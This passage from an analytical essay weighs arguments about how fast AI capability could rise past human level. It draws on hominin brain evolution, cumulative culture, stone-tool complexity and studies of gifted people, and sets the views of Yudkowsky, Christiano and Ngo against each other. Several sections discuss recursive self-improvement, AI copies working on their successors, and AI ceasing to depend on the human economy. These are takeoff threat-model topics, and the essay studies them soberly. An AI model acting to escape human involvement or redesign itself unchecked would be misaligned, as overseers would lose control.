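The comparison was imperfect. Many of the apes were much older than the children, whose physical reasoning would keep improving for years, and the experimenters were human, which probably made the social tasks harder for the apes. Still, the result makes it unlikely that humans begin life with a large, uniform advantage in thinking. Their early advantage is mostly in learning from others, which matters a great deal for a species with cumulative culture.

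### Were the returns to better brains falling?

Yudkowsky uses this history to argue against the view that returns to intelligence diminish so steeply that each further gain in thinking requires exponentially more resources than the one before.

He first compares how long each step took. By his dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If the later improvement had been ten times as hard as the earlier one, we might expect it to have taken 32 million years. One objection is that three named fossils prove nothing about the amount of progress between them. He replies that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain size all appear to have changed at a steady or slightly rising pace.

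Yudkowsky also argues from energy use. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or muscles. A mutation might let a brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy rather than 20. If extra thinking were of little benefit, natural selection should then favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for the rest of the body. But hominin brains grew, so he infers that better brain organisation made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

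This also rules out some extreme views. Going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* took a brain about three times as large, not a hundred times. But he admits that we can learn very little from this about the actual size of the returns.

Yudkowsky also argues from population genetics that brain evolution would have practically stopped if improvements to the brain had come to bring very small benefits. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with an advantage of 3 per cent has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.03 per cent, the chance is 0.06 per cent and the time is about 87,500 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about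 2.2 million years, longer than the whole interval from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*.

The calculation has a gap, which he partly acknowledges. It is about reproductive success, and if mates or allies always prefer whoever is slightly cleverer, a tiny improvement in thinking can lead to many more offspring. The gains in thinking could then shrink while the gains in offspring stayed large. Selection can also change a trait by making many existing gene variants a little more common, without waiting for any new mutation to take over the population.

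#### Selection did not push evenly

The argument from time works best if selection for intelligence was roughly constant, but the evidence suggests it was not. Yudkowsky himself thinks it probably increased, because the more hominins did with their brains, the more their rivalries depended on intelligence. A thousand years of strong selection can raise intelligence more than a hundred thousand years of weak selection, so equal periods of time need not involve equal amounts of selection.

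Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, examined 285 measurements of skull capacity. They repeated the analysis on a thousand versions of the data because some dates and family relationships are doubtful. After allowing for body size, they found that brains grew at different rates in different species, and faster in later ones. This counts against a single, constant pressure over millions of years. It is compatible with a feedback loop in which larger brains supported more language, technology or social life, which in turn favoured still larger brains, but skull measurements cannot establish that such a loop existed.

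Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, gives another reason why the time between two fossils is a poor measure of how difficult it was to get from one to the other. He estimates that hominin brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations per generation, while the total change over 3.2 million years was about 13 standard deviations. If every step had gone in the same direction at the typical rate, the whole increase would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or about 2,200 years. No real population could be expected to keep that up, but the comparison shows how much of the change between generations must have cancelled out.

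Yudkowsky's conclusion is modest enough that it can survive much of this. He says that if selection became stronger, the fossils no longer show that improvements were getting easier, but they are still hard to square with improvements getting much harder. He thinks it would take a great deal of extra selection, at just the right time, to hide such a rise in difficulty. He may be right, but Püschel and colleagues find that brain growth sped up, and the fossils alone do not show how much of that came from stronger selection.

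#### Smooth growth or jumps?

Researchers disagree about how brain size increased. Gingerich combined 233 specimens from 14 earlier studies and found two long periods of little change, from 3.2 to 2 million years ago and from 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago, each followed by a period of growth. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes a gradual trend with large jumps about 1.9 million and 100,000 years ago, and links the earlier jump to a time when lakes in East Africa repeatedly filled and dried up.

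Püschel and colleagues argue that brains grew gradually within species rather than in short bursts between long pauses. Another possibility, which *Through Time and Across Traits* traces to Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, is that individual species hardly changed. Average brain size would then have risen because large-brained species outlasted the others.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a series of improvements in which each made the next worthwhile. Brain growth within species would support it best, and the survival of the largest-brained species would support it least, because average brain size could then rise even though no single lineage had improved the whole way. The larger dataset of Püschel and colleagues favours growth within species, though all these studies use many of the same skulls.

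#### Rivals that nearly caught up

Yudkowsky also argues that if intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have caught up. He compares intelligence with poison, which millions of species have and none has monopolised. He therefore sees humans' large lead over all other animals as a sign that returns were not falling.

The fossil record gives a different result on this test than living species do. Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew independently in at least three lines of *Homo* during the same period, and Neanderthal brains averaged within 6 per cent of those of Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. For most of the last two million years, the leader did have close competitors, at least in brain size. They later died out, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees is so wide today partly because no species in between survived.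 The parallel growth mainly weakens the inference from human dominance. It does not prove that returns were falling, because the three lines shared an ancestor whose brain was already fairly large.

#### From hominids to engineers

Even if the fossils have been read correctly, a conclusion about machines requires two more steps. For the first, Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find improvements at least as easily as natural selection does because engineers, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead. If engineers needed 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to equal *Homo sapiens*. But he accepts that progress might get harder for engineers at a different point than it did for evolution. If reaching *Homo erectus* were far easier for engineers than for evolution, and the rest only slightly easier, engineers would slow down after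 *Homo erectus* even though evolution did not.

The other step goes from the range below human level to the range above it, where there is no fossil evidence. Yudkowsky says there is no known reason for difficulty to rise sharply just past the human level. He adds that the human mind is clearly far from the best possible design, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

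However, if growing brains are a sign of strong returns, as Yudkowsky's argument from energy holds, shrinking brains should be a sign of weaker ones, and human brains have recently shrunk. In a note, he allows that the returns may have levelled off, either because larger brains stopped improving thought as much or because better thought stopped leading to more children. Only the first would matter for AI. We cannot tell from skulls which one happened, so we cannot use this evidence to judge the returns in the part of the range closest to "just above human".

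### A threshold between chimpanzee and human

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a different lesson on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book. They write that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that humans have no special module for engineering. The most obvious difference is that the human brain is three or four times as large. It grew in small steps, yet humans have been to the Moon. They conclude that gradual growth crossed at least one threshold, and that the same could "probably" happen with AI.

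Neuron counts make the puzzle harder. A chimpanzee has about four times as many cortical neurons as a rhesus monkey, while a human has only about two and a half times as many as a chimpanzee. Yet the second increase had far larger consequences. If achievement rose in proportion to the number of neurons, or even to the number of doublings, the first increase would have mattered more.

This is good evidence that achievement can rise steeply while neurons increase smoothly, but much weaker evidence that brain size caused the rise. The prefrontal cortex also came to take up a larger share of the brain, and new human-specific genes appeared. Yudkowsky also argued in 2013 that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how the brain works, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size had been enough. If he was right,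 making a chimpanzee-like mind three times larger would not make it human.

Language models provide a rough check. According to the website, OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, was 1.8 trillion, an increase of about five quadruplings. The models became far more useful, but by the website's account these advances did not take AI "all the way". Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which change mattered in humans, but they mention communication, abstract thought, and the possibility that many abilities each had to become good enough before they worked together. They also point out that AI had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so a threshold that was decisive for hominins may not be one for machines.

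#### Was evolution aiming at something else?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano explains the sudden gap differently, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on Astral Codex Ten. Christiano argues that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for their ability to design technology, do science or build up a culture, because their survival didn't depend on it. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could therefore remain unused for millions of years. Once the abilities began to help hominins survive, progress was fast because the easy improvements were still available.

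Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does, sales leap, though the company has not become much better at making things. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to build useful systems all along, so they should adopt easy improvements as soon as they appear. On this view, the human leap came from developing a neglected ability, and AI should improve more smoothly.

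Yudkowsky replies that generality made the difference. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people happened to produce a brain that could also learn nuclear physics. He partly concedes Christiano's point, saying that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people deliberately aim for general ability. But he does not think it is clear that a nearly human-level system with much less practical impact will probably come first. After following the exchange, Alexander decided that the chimpanzee comparison should not carry much weight.

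Christiano's objection is strong against predictions of a jump in abilities that developers routinely measure and reward. It is weaker for abilities that developers have no good way to measure, or that are useless until several others are in place.

#### Large brains without a takeoff

The timing also fits poorly with the threshold argument. Hominins with brains of more than 1,200 ml lived 600,000 years ago. Our own species is about 300,000 years old, and its Ice Age members, like Neanderthals, had brains larger than the present average. Yet farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and science much later. If reaching some brain size was enough to produce them, they still took more than 10,000 generations to appear.

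One reply is that the decisive change was in the brain but not in its volume. Tattersall and colleagues believe that people whose brains were already capable of language invented it, which allowed them to think in symbols, and that modern thinking was a departure from the long trend towards larger brains rather than its result. A late genetic change that added neurons to the frontal cortex, as Pinson and colleagues propose for TKTL1, would also fit this reply. But language leaves no fossils, and a change that can be dated only by its supposed effects could be made to fit a delay of any length.

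The other reply is that humans already had capable enough brains but had not yet accumulated the knowledge. Even people who learn well from one another need time, a large enough population and luck to build up useful knowledge. In that case, an individual *Homo sapiens* of 200,000 years ago may have been about as capable as a person born today, and most of the gap between what chimpanzees and modern humans can do would have opened after the key biological changes were complete.

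## Was the human leap made by better brains or by accumulated culture?

If people living 200,000 years ago were about as capable as people born today, something besides the brain must explain most of the progress from stone blades to power stations. The usual candidate is cumulative culture. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the biologist Peter Richerson did much to work out how it could have started and why it might have changed our bodies and brains as well as our tools.

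*Simulation and social network analysis provide insight*, a study of tool use in macaques, describes two rival accounts. In one, genetic changes made our ancestors better at solving problems, and the tools they built made problem-solving even more advantageous. In the other, social learning let information build up over generations without requiring selection for particular mental abilities. Most of the debate is about how much each contributed.

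### How copying can start a cascade

The cultural account starts with faithful copying. Suppose a band of hominins invents one useful technique in each generation, and each technique it already has survives into the next generation with probability p. The band's stock of techniques settles at 1/(1 − p), which is 2 if p is 0.5, 10 if p is 0.9, and 100 if p is 0.99.

A child who learns well benefits more from that ability when there are a hundred techniques to learn than when there are two. Natural selection therefore favours good learners more strongly as the stock of techniques grows, and good learners copy more faithfully, which makes the stock grow further. On this view, culture was both a cause and an effect of larger brains.

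People also get ideas for new techniques from existing ones. If each technique leads on average to 0.02 new ones per generation, it leaves p + 0.02 techniques in the next generation, and that sum acts as the multiplication factor k. At p = 0.97 the sum is 0.99, and the stock levels off at a hundred techniques. At p = 0.99 the sum is 1.01, and the stock eventually doubles every 70 generations, or roughly every 1,700 years. The numbers are invented, but they show how a slight improvement in copying could turn a stagnant culture into a growing one.

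If the cultural account is right, the human leap involved a loop in which knowledge helped people find more knowledge. This loop could continue without further changes to the brain, unlike the one Good described, in which a mind redesigns itself. The account also changes what we can infer about the steep slope from the gap between apes and humans. A small change in a mind could still have had enormous consequences, but only for a group and after thousands of generations.

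### Three million years of stone tools

Stone tools are the best evidence of when knowledge began to accumulate. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured the tools' complexity by analysing the sequences of actions needed to make them. To find out how complex a tool can be without cumulative culture, they also looked at tools used by other primates, stones flaked at random, and the work of people who had never made a stone tool before. The table lists the number of steps in each period, from Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), alongside average brain volumes from Tattersall and colleagues.

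| Period | Steps to make a tool | Average brain volume of species from the period |
|---|---|---|
| Without cumulative culture | 1–6 | |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 | 446–609 ml |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | 825–959 ml |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | 1,227–1,499 ml |

Making a sharpened flake in Ethiopia 2.6 million years ago took three steps, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. Making a blade in Finland about 10,000 years ago took 19. Neanderthal tools took between nine and 13, and some were more complex than *Homo sapiens* tools of the same period.

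Brain volume rose by more than half between the first two periods, while the most complex tools took only one more step to make. Afterwards, brains grew proportionally more slowly, but the number of steps in the most complex tools more than doubled. This fits the idea that accumulated knowledge replaced biological change as the main driver of progress, but it also fits the idea that nobody could make a ten-step tool without a brain of about 1,200 ml. The timing alone therefore can't settle the dispute.

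Hominin brains were already about three times the size of a chimpanzee's by 600,000 years ago. If culture began to accumulate only then, something else must have enlarged them, which is a problem for the claim that cumulative culture drove the growth of the brain. One suggestion from Arizona State University is that hominins who needed tools to get at meat and marrow evolved larger brains and longer lives, which later made cumulative culture possible.

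The starting date could be wrong, however. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), a doctoral dissertation by the same archaeologist, compared 1,197 collections of tools with primate tools and random flaking, and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. Paige was much less sure about when accumulation sped up. The best-supported dates fell within the last million years, but they were sensitive to errors in dating and to the larger number of recent sites.

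Stone tools are also only part of the record. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that people may have accumulated knowledge earlier about ropes, nets or wooden structures, which would have left no trace. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between early African sites large enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make stone tools. This continuity does not prove that hominins copied the details of toolmaking from one another, because they could have kept rediscovering a simple three-step technique.

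Some evidence supports the feedback between knowledge and learning. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) considered what kind of teaching each of 103 Stone Age practices would require. They found that more demanding practices and more complex teaching emerged together. They think that open explanation, perhaps with gestures and words, existed by 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was decisive for modern language. But the finding depends on modern archaeologists' judgments of how hard a practice is to learn, and the researchers admit their own background affects those judgments.

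### Did larger groups have better tools?

If the cultural account is right, larger groups should keep more knowledge. Suppose each young person has a one in five chance of mastering a difficult skill. If five people try, the chance that all of them fail and the skill disappears is 33 per cent. If twenty try, it is about 1 per cent. Larger groups also contain more people who might invent something.

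In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies to test whether larger populations had more kinds of tool. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. There were exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, fewer than Tikopia, which had 1,500 people and 22.

Tasmania is the most disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. Henrich argued in 2004 that this group lost bone tools and fitted clothing because it was too small to preserve its more difficult skills. Critics reply that Tasmanians may have stopped making things that were no longer worth the effort, and that mainlanders invented some of the missing tools only after the separation. With only one island, researchers cannot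 separate the effect of a small population from the effects of climate, diet and isolation.

*Complexity and technological evolution* points out that some laboratory experiments have shown that group size affects whether people can maintain a complex technology, but not that larger groups make technology more complex. The second effect matters more for whether gains would cascade, because preventing losses of knowledge raises k but cannot by itself make a chain grow.

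### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can copy

If copying started the human cascade, other animals presumably lack something that copying requires. One proposal is that apes cannot copy know-how. On this view, each ape reinvents a behaviour for itself, perhaps after another ape's activity draws its attention to the right place or object, so a group never gets beyond what a single member could invent.

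van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this on 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball inside, and push it shut. In three months, with about 75 balls lying nearby, none of them managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups. Fourteen of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the trick, each after watching at least nine successful attempts. It was not easy for them. One female watched 406 and never solved it.

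Even bumblebees can learn from each other a behaviour that they don't work out on their own. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), a bee had to open a box by pushing a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then pushing a red tab to reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. But five of 15 bees learned to do it by foraging beside a trained bee.

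All five learners had teachers that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, and the learners often followed so closely that they practically made the movement themselves. They may therefore have learned without imitating in the usual sense.

These experiments weaken the claim that only humans can learn what they could not invent. They do not show culture accumulating, because neither group of researchers tested whether the animals would add a further improvement and pass it on. Bumblebee colonies in temperate regions also die out each year, leaving young queens little chance to learn from experienced workers. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn to make and use sharp stone tools despite human help.

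The results make more sense if humans differ from other animals only in degree. An animal may copy a few techniques but lose them, or fail to extend them, so often that k stays below 1. A modest improvement in memory, patience or communication might then be enough to start accumulation. But better general reasoning could also start it by helping individuals combine the techniques they had copied, so the animal experiments do not rule out better brains as the explanation.

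Herrmann and colleagues found the human talent for social learning in toddlers, but this does not show that the talent came before accumulated culture. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against inferring the cause of a change from the traits that are unusual today. Humans may have become exceptional learners because their ancestors already had a culture worth learning.

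### Would AI cross the same threshold?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo once thought the human takeoff was a fairly convincing reason to expect an AI takeoff, but he became less convinced when he looked into how the human one happened. In an online conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021), he argues that a sharp cultural shift caused part of the human leap, and that nothing like it will happen when people train AI. He thinks the shift was sharp because our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn from, and that they would have developed more gradually if they had. AI systems, by contrast, learn from what people have written.

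This is an argument against using the human leap as evidence for a steep slope. If culture produced most of the leap, and AI already has that culture, a small improvement to an AI should not bring thousands of years of progress at once.

Quintin Pope reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, where he rejects a more specific analogy between evolution and AI training. Some people expect AI training to produce a learner inside the system that improves far faster than training can improve it, just as evolution produced people whose knowledge grew far faster than their genes changed. He argues that before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it, so passing knowledge on made an enormous difference. But AI training already keeps what it has learned from one step to the next.

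But Ngo's argument is stronger below human level than above it. Human writing can help an AI catch up with human knowledge. Beyond that, the AI has no more advanced species to learn from and must make its own discoveries, as our ancestors did. If the lack of a teacher made the human threshold sharp, it could do the same for an AI at the frontier. However, the AI starts there with science, written records and computers, so it has already passed the threshold of learning to accumulate knowledge at all. Ngo's argument would be much weaker if AI systems trained on human culture suddenly gained many new abilities after a minor change in design.

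Ngo also argues that we should generally expect few jumps in AI's impact because humans will fill in whatever AI cannot do. An AI that writes good code but chooses poor experiments becomes useful as soon as a person chooses the experiments for it. A chimpanzee with only some of the abilities needed for engineering would have had nobody to supply the rest.

Yudkowsky accepts much of this argument about the jump in effects. He expects AI to add one superhuman ability at a time to industries that remain mostly human, with little effect on world output, but he worries about the point where AI no longer needs the human economy.

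A simple example shows how both of them could be right. Imagine a project with ten tasks that each take a person one day, and an AI that does any task it has mastered in a hundredth of the time. With five tasks automated, the project goes about twice as fast. With nine, it goes about nine times as fast, because a person still needs a day for the last task. With all ten, it goes a hundred times as fast. People make the early gains gradual by doing the tasks the AI can't, but they also slow the project until the AI can do every task. The final jump would be smaller if AI had already been helping people with the last task, as it probably would in practice. Ngo's argument would be weaker if removing the last human from a process regularly sped it up far more than automating the earlier parts.

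#### Copies that share thoughts

Yudkowsky replies that a list of advantages unique to humans is only half of the comparison, because AI will have advantages that humans lacked. He says human brains "don't scale and mesh". People cannot join two brains into a larger one, but a developer may be able to run more and more of an AI. He compares this to human communication, "but squared".

In the copying model, p is practically 1 for an AI, because a copy has everything that its original had learned. The stock of knowledge would then keep growing as long as each discovery led to any new ones. But perfect copying does not make discoveries easier to find, so growth could still become very slow if each one leads to fewer others than the last.

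Ngo objected that it was hard to get neural networks to use more computing power while they were running. That was a fair description of 2021, but developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which lets the models use extra computing power. Yudkowsky replied that if a design has trouble using more computing power, researchers will probably replace it before anyone reaches general intelligence.

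Running many copies matters mainly for the runaway loop, because the copies could work on their successors. It would also let developers increase capability without waiting for a better design. Evidence that large groups of AI systems get little more done than small ones would count against Yudkowsky. Copies of the same model might share blind spots, for example, or spend most of their time coordinating.

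#### Should we expect thresholds we cannot name?

Yudkowsky also replies that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth relationships, and that we imagine a single smooth curve only because we do not know the details. Since human history had a threshold in communication or culture, he thinks we should "guess some weird thresholds will also pop up" with AI, rather than treat the human threshold as a peculiarity and expect AI's story to be simpler.

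This argument is a sensible warning against assuming smooth progress, and it applies to both the steep slope and the jump in effects. But it gives us no way to tell where a threshold lies. If three thresholds were scattered at random over ten equal stretches of progress, the chance that the stretch just above human level contained at least one would be about 27 per cent. AI may have passed some thresholds already, and others may lie far above human level. Because the argument makes no definite prediction, no single smooth episode could refute it, but a long series of smooth gains in many abilities would make it less persuasive.

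He does offer one reason to think that humans are near the bottom of the range where science is possible. When a social species has only recently begun to do something collectively, he says, it probably began when its cleverest members could barely manage it. If so, intelligence far above ours may be possible. The cultural account weakens this inference, because people may have had enough ability for science long before they had the writing, instruments and institutions it needed. In that case, we could infer little from its late arrival about how close our brains are to the minimum.

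### What was evolution selecting for?

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano attributes the leap to a late change in what evolution was selecting for. This explanation does not depend on whether genes or culture contributed more to the leap. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss the essay at length.

He adds that the more plausible Christiano's explanation was to begin with, the less we can learn from the human leap about intelligence itself. Suppose that before looking at human evolution, we think there is a 20 per cent chance that intelligence naturally improves in jumps, which would make a human leap certain. Suppose too that if it does not, changes in selection still have a 50 per cent chance of producing a leap. Seeing the leap then only doubles the odds that intelligence improves in jumps, raising the probability from 20 to 33 per cent. If changes in selection had only a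 10 per cent chance of producing a leap, the probability would rise to 71 per cent.

Yudkowsky replies to this argument against the steep slope that the slope must exist whatever evolution was selecting for, because a fairly small number of new genes turned an ape into a general learner. He concludes that small changes can have very broad benefits. He also complains that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default without using what we know about the human curve to derive one for AI.

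Both could accept that such changes exist. The forum comment *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* says that simple changes must have made apes much better at accumulating culture, or humans could hardly have evolved. It says the real question is whether AI developers would overlook equally simple and powerful changes.

The history of stone tools doesn't fit easily with either Christiano's account or Yudkowsky's. Hominins seem to have used stone tools to get food from the beginning, so there was presumably some selection for using them well. Yet for more than two million years, toolmaking stayed close to what inexperienced people can manage. On Christiano's account, progress should have been steadier once tools mattered, unless selection for using simple tools did little to favour accumulating knowledge. Yudkowsky's account has to allow for the long delay between the genetic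 changes and most of their results, since humans could master many subjects only after culture had brought them within reach. A sudden jump in an ability that developers had been measuring and trying hard to improve would be much better evidence against Christiano's account than anything in the fossil record.

Christiano made a separate argument about the loop in a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky. They discussed what would happen if AI systems worked on AI without human help. Yudkowsky expected progress to take off at some high enough level, as it had when humans emerged from earlier hominins. Christiano asked why such systems would achieve almost nothing and then suddenly improve very fast. He thinks a new process takes over when it becomes about as fast as the old one, because if it were much faster by then, it would have taken over sooner. He thinks culture overtook genetic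 evolution in this way.

The tool record gives Christiano some support. The longest toolmaking sequences went from seven steps to 18 in 600,000 years, doubling about every 440,000 years. Hominin brains had taken about 1.4 million years to double in size, from *Homo habilis* to *Homo heidelbergensis*. Steps and millilitres are not comparable units, but nothing in these figures suggests that culture was advancing rapidly when it first became important. If AI follows the same pattern, it should contribute substantially to AI research while progress is still near the human pace, and progress should speed up only after that. Christiano would be wrong if AI systems contributed almost nothing until one missing part was in place, and then immediately outpaced the researchers who built them.

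## What do differences among people suggest about minds slightly smarter than any human?

Nobody can yet study minds well above the best human, but people differ enough in ability for us to see how achievement changes near the top of the human range. Comparing people also avoids many of the problems of comparing humans with chimpanzees, because people belong to one species and often to one culture. A steep slope just above the human range is more plausible if achievement rises faster and faster towards the top of it, and less plausible if achievement levels off. We can learn much less about the runaway loop from these comparisons, since no person has ever redesigned their own brain.

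### Children who took a test for school-leavers

The most useful studies measure people's ability first and then track what they later achieve. The psychologist Julian Stanley began one of these, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports more than 5,000 participants in five cohorts.

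Most of them were about 12 years old when they took the SAT, an American university entrance test designed for students several years older. On a test for their own age, many would have answered nearly everything correctly, so the researchers could not have told the very able from the exceptional. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* calls the SAT's extra room at the top of the scale "measurement headroom".

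The main comparisons are between people who all scored in the top 1 per cent for their age. If ability follows a bell curve, the middle person in the top quarter of this group is about 0.65 standard deviations above the middle person in the bottom quarter, or about 10 points on the usual IQ scale.

Even this gap was visible in later life. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls for 20 years. Those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to earn a doctorate, a patent or tenure at a top-50 American university. The paper also describes an earlier comparison in which the top quarter did better than the bottom quarter on more than 90 per cent of 37 educational measures.

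Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) compared participants whose highest degrees were at the same level, because a doctorate can itself open the way to a research career. Those with higher childhood scores still tended to have more scientific publications and patents. *Improving Gifted Talent Development* argues for helping gifted children, and its review finds no apparent threshold beyond which more aptitude stops mattering.

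The researchers also developed ways to help gifted children learn faster. If the highest scorers received the most encouragement, some of their later success may be due to that rather than to their ability.

High scores were also far from a guarantee of exceptional achievement. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a post by a former participant on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, quotes the results for two cohorts after four decades. Participants had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents, but only 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university.

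So the benefits of ability continue at least up to the top 1 per cent, but it is harder to tell whether they accelerate. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites a Finnish finding that looks like acceleration. About 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a military test of visual reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median.

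A threshold effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose that people become inventors if their ability and their luck, both measured in standard deviations from the average, add up to more than 3. Their chances would then be as follows:

| Ability | Chance of becoming an inventor |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.1% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 2.3% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 16% |
| 3 standard deviations above | 50% |
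| 4 standard deviations above | 84% |
| 5 standard deviations above | 98% |

The steps in ability are equal, but the first adds about two percentage points and the third adds 34. After the fourth step, most people succeed at the task and the gains shrink. A mind just above the human range would only be more certain to succeed at the same task. Someone who saw only the first three steps might expect it to do far better, but that would require harder tasks worth attempting.

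### Sweden's highest earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examined how able people were at each level of success, using the wages of 59,000 Swedish men and the cognitive tests they had taken as conscripts at 18 or 19.

Better-paid men generally had clearly higher ability scores. But above €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. The top 1 per cent earned twice as much as the next group down, according to Linköping University (2023).

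Both this and the American results can be true, even though they seem to conflict. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 young people, 100 are brilliant. Each brilliant person has a 5 per cent chance of getting a job in the top tier of pay and a 60 per cent chance of getting one in the tier below. For everyone else the chances are 1 per cent and 10 per cent. The top tier then has five brilliant people and 99 others, and the tier below has 60 and 990. Brilliant people therefore make up 4.8 per cent of the top tier and 5.7 per cent of the one below, even though brilliance makes a person five times as likely to reach the top.

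Luck can produce such a pattern if early success makes later success more likely. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which this happens. Extremely skilled people are rare, and luck cannot improve their results by much. Moderately skilled people are far more common, so the lucky ones can outnumber the extremely skilled at the top. Keuschnigg and colleagues also point to family background, which can help people get into the best-paying jobs.

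Pay also measures something different from scientific achievement. Böhm, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found that talent in Swedish finance did not improve, on average or at the top, while the industry's pay advantage rose sharply. If people can earn much more by choosing the right industry, the highest salaries are a poor guide to what the most capable people can do.

The coarseness of the Swedish test probably does not explain the plateau, though it may have kept the test from picking out exceptional people. The test gave each man a score from one to nine, and on a standard scale of this kind, roughly the best 4 per cent all get a nine. A good engineering student and a future Einstein could have the same score. But Finland's army uses the same kind of scale, and Terviö got almost the same curve when he replaced that scale with a much finer one.

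The plateau may not hold outside Sweden. The research covered only Swedish men and their cognitive skills, and University of Amsterdam (2023) noted that it did not establish how far the findings apply to other countries. Terviö found that the Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar for the lower 90 per cent of earners, but the Finnish curve gets steeper at the top.

Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then found the same steepening in Finland and Norway, with data on more than 350,000 men in each country. They report in their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), that the top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners, who scored only half a standard deviation above the bottom 1 per cent. Terviö had suggested that the Finnish and Swedish results might differ because the two datasets separate earnings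 from capital income differently, or because future high earners in Sweden tried less hard on the test, but he called the reason a mystery.

The earnings data from three similar countries conflict, so they do not show that the returns to intelligence stop near the top. The childhood tests are better evidence because they show how people's achievements vary with ability, rather than how able people are at each salary.

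### Why a few scientists produce so much

A small minority of scientists produces a large share of papers and discoveries. Small advantages can multiply into large differences in output, so these scientists need not be far more able than their colleagues.

Suppose a scientist's output is the product of eight factors, such as choosing a good problem, having ideas, spotting mistakes and finishing the work, so a shortfall in any one reduces the value of the others. A scientist who is 25 per cent better than a colleague at each will produce nearly six times as much (1.25⁸ ≈ 5.96). Early success can widen the gap further by attracting money, students and collaborators.

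This would also help explain why such scientists are rare. Kell (2014) points out that very few people have several largely unrelated qualities at exceptional levels. If four independent qualities are each found in one person in ten, only one person in 10,000 has all four.

Uneven output is therefore weak evidence that any single mental ability is unevenly distributed. But multiplication could still make an AI's output rise steeply. A new design that made a system 25 per cent better at all eight things would raise its output nearly sixfold, while one that improved only one of them by that amount would raise output by 25 per cent. The size of the gain would depend largely on whether small changes to an AI improve many of its abilities at once.

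### The argument from Einstein

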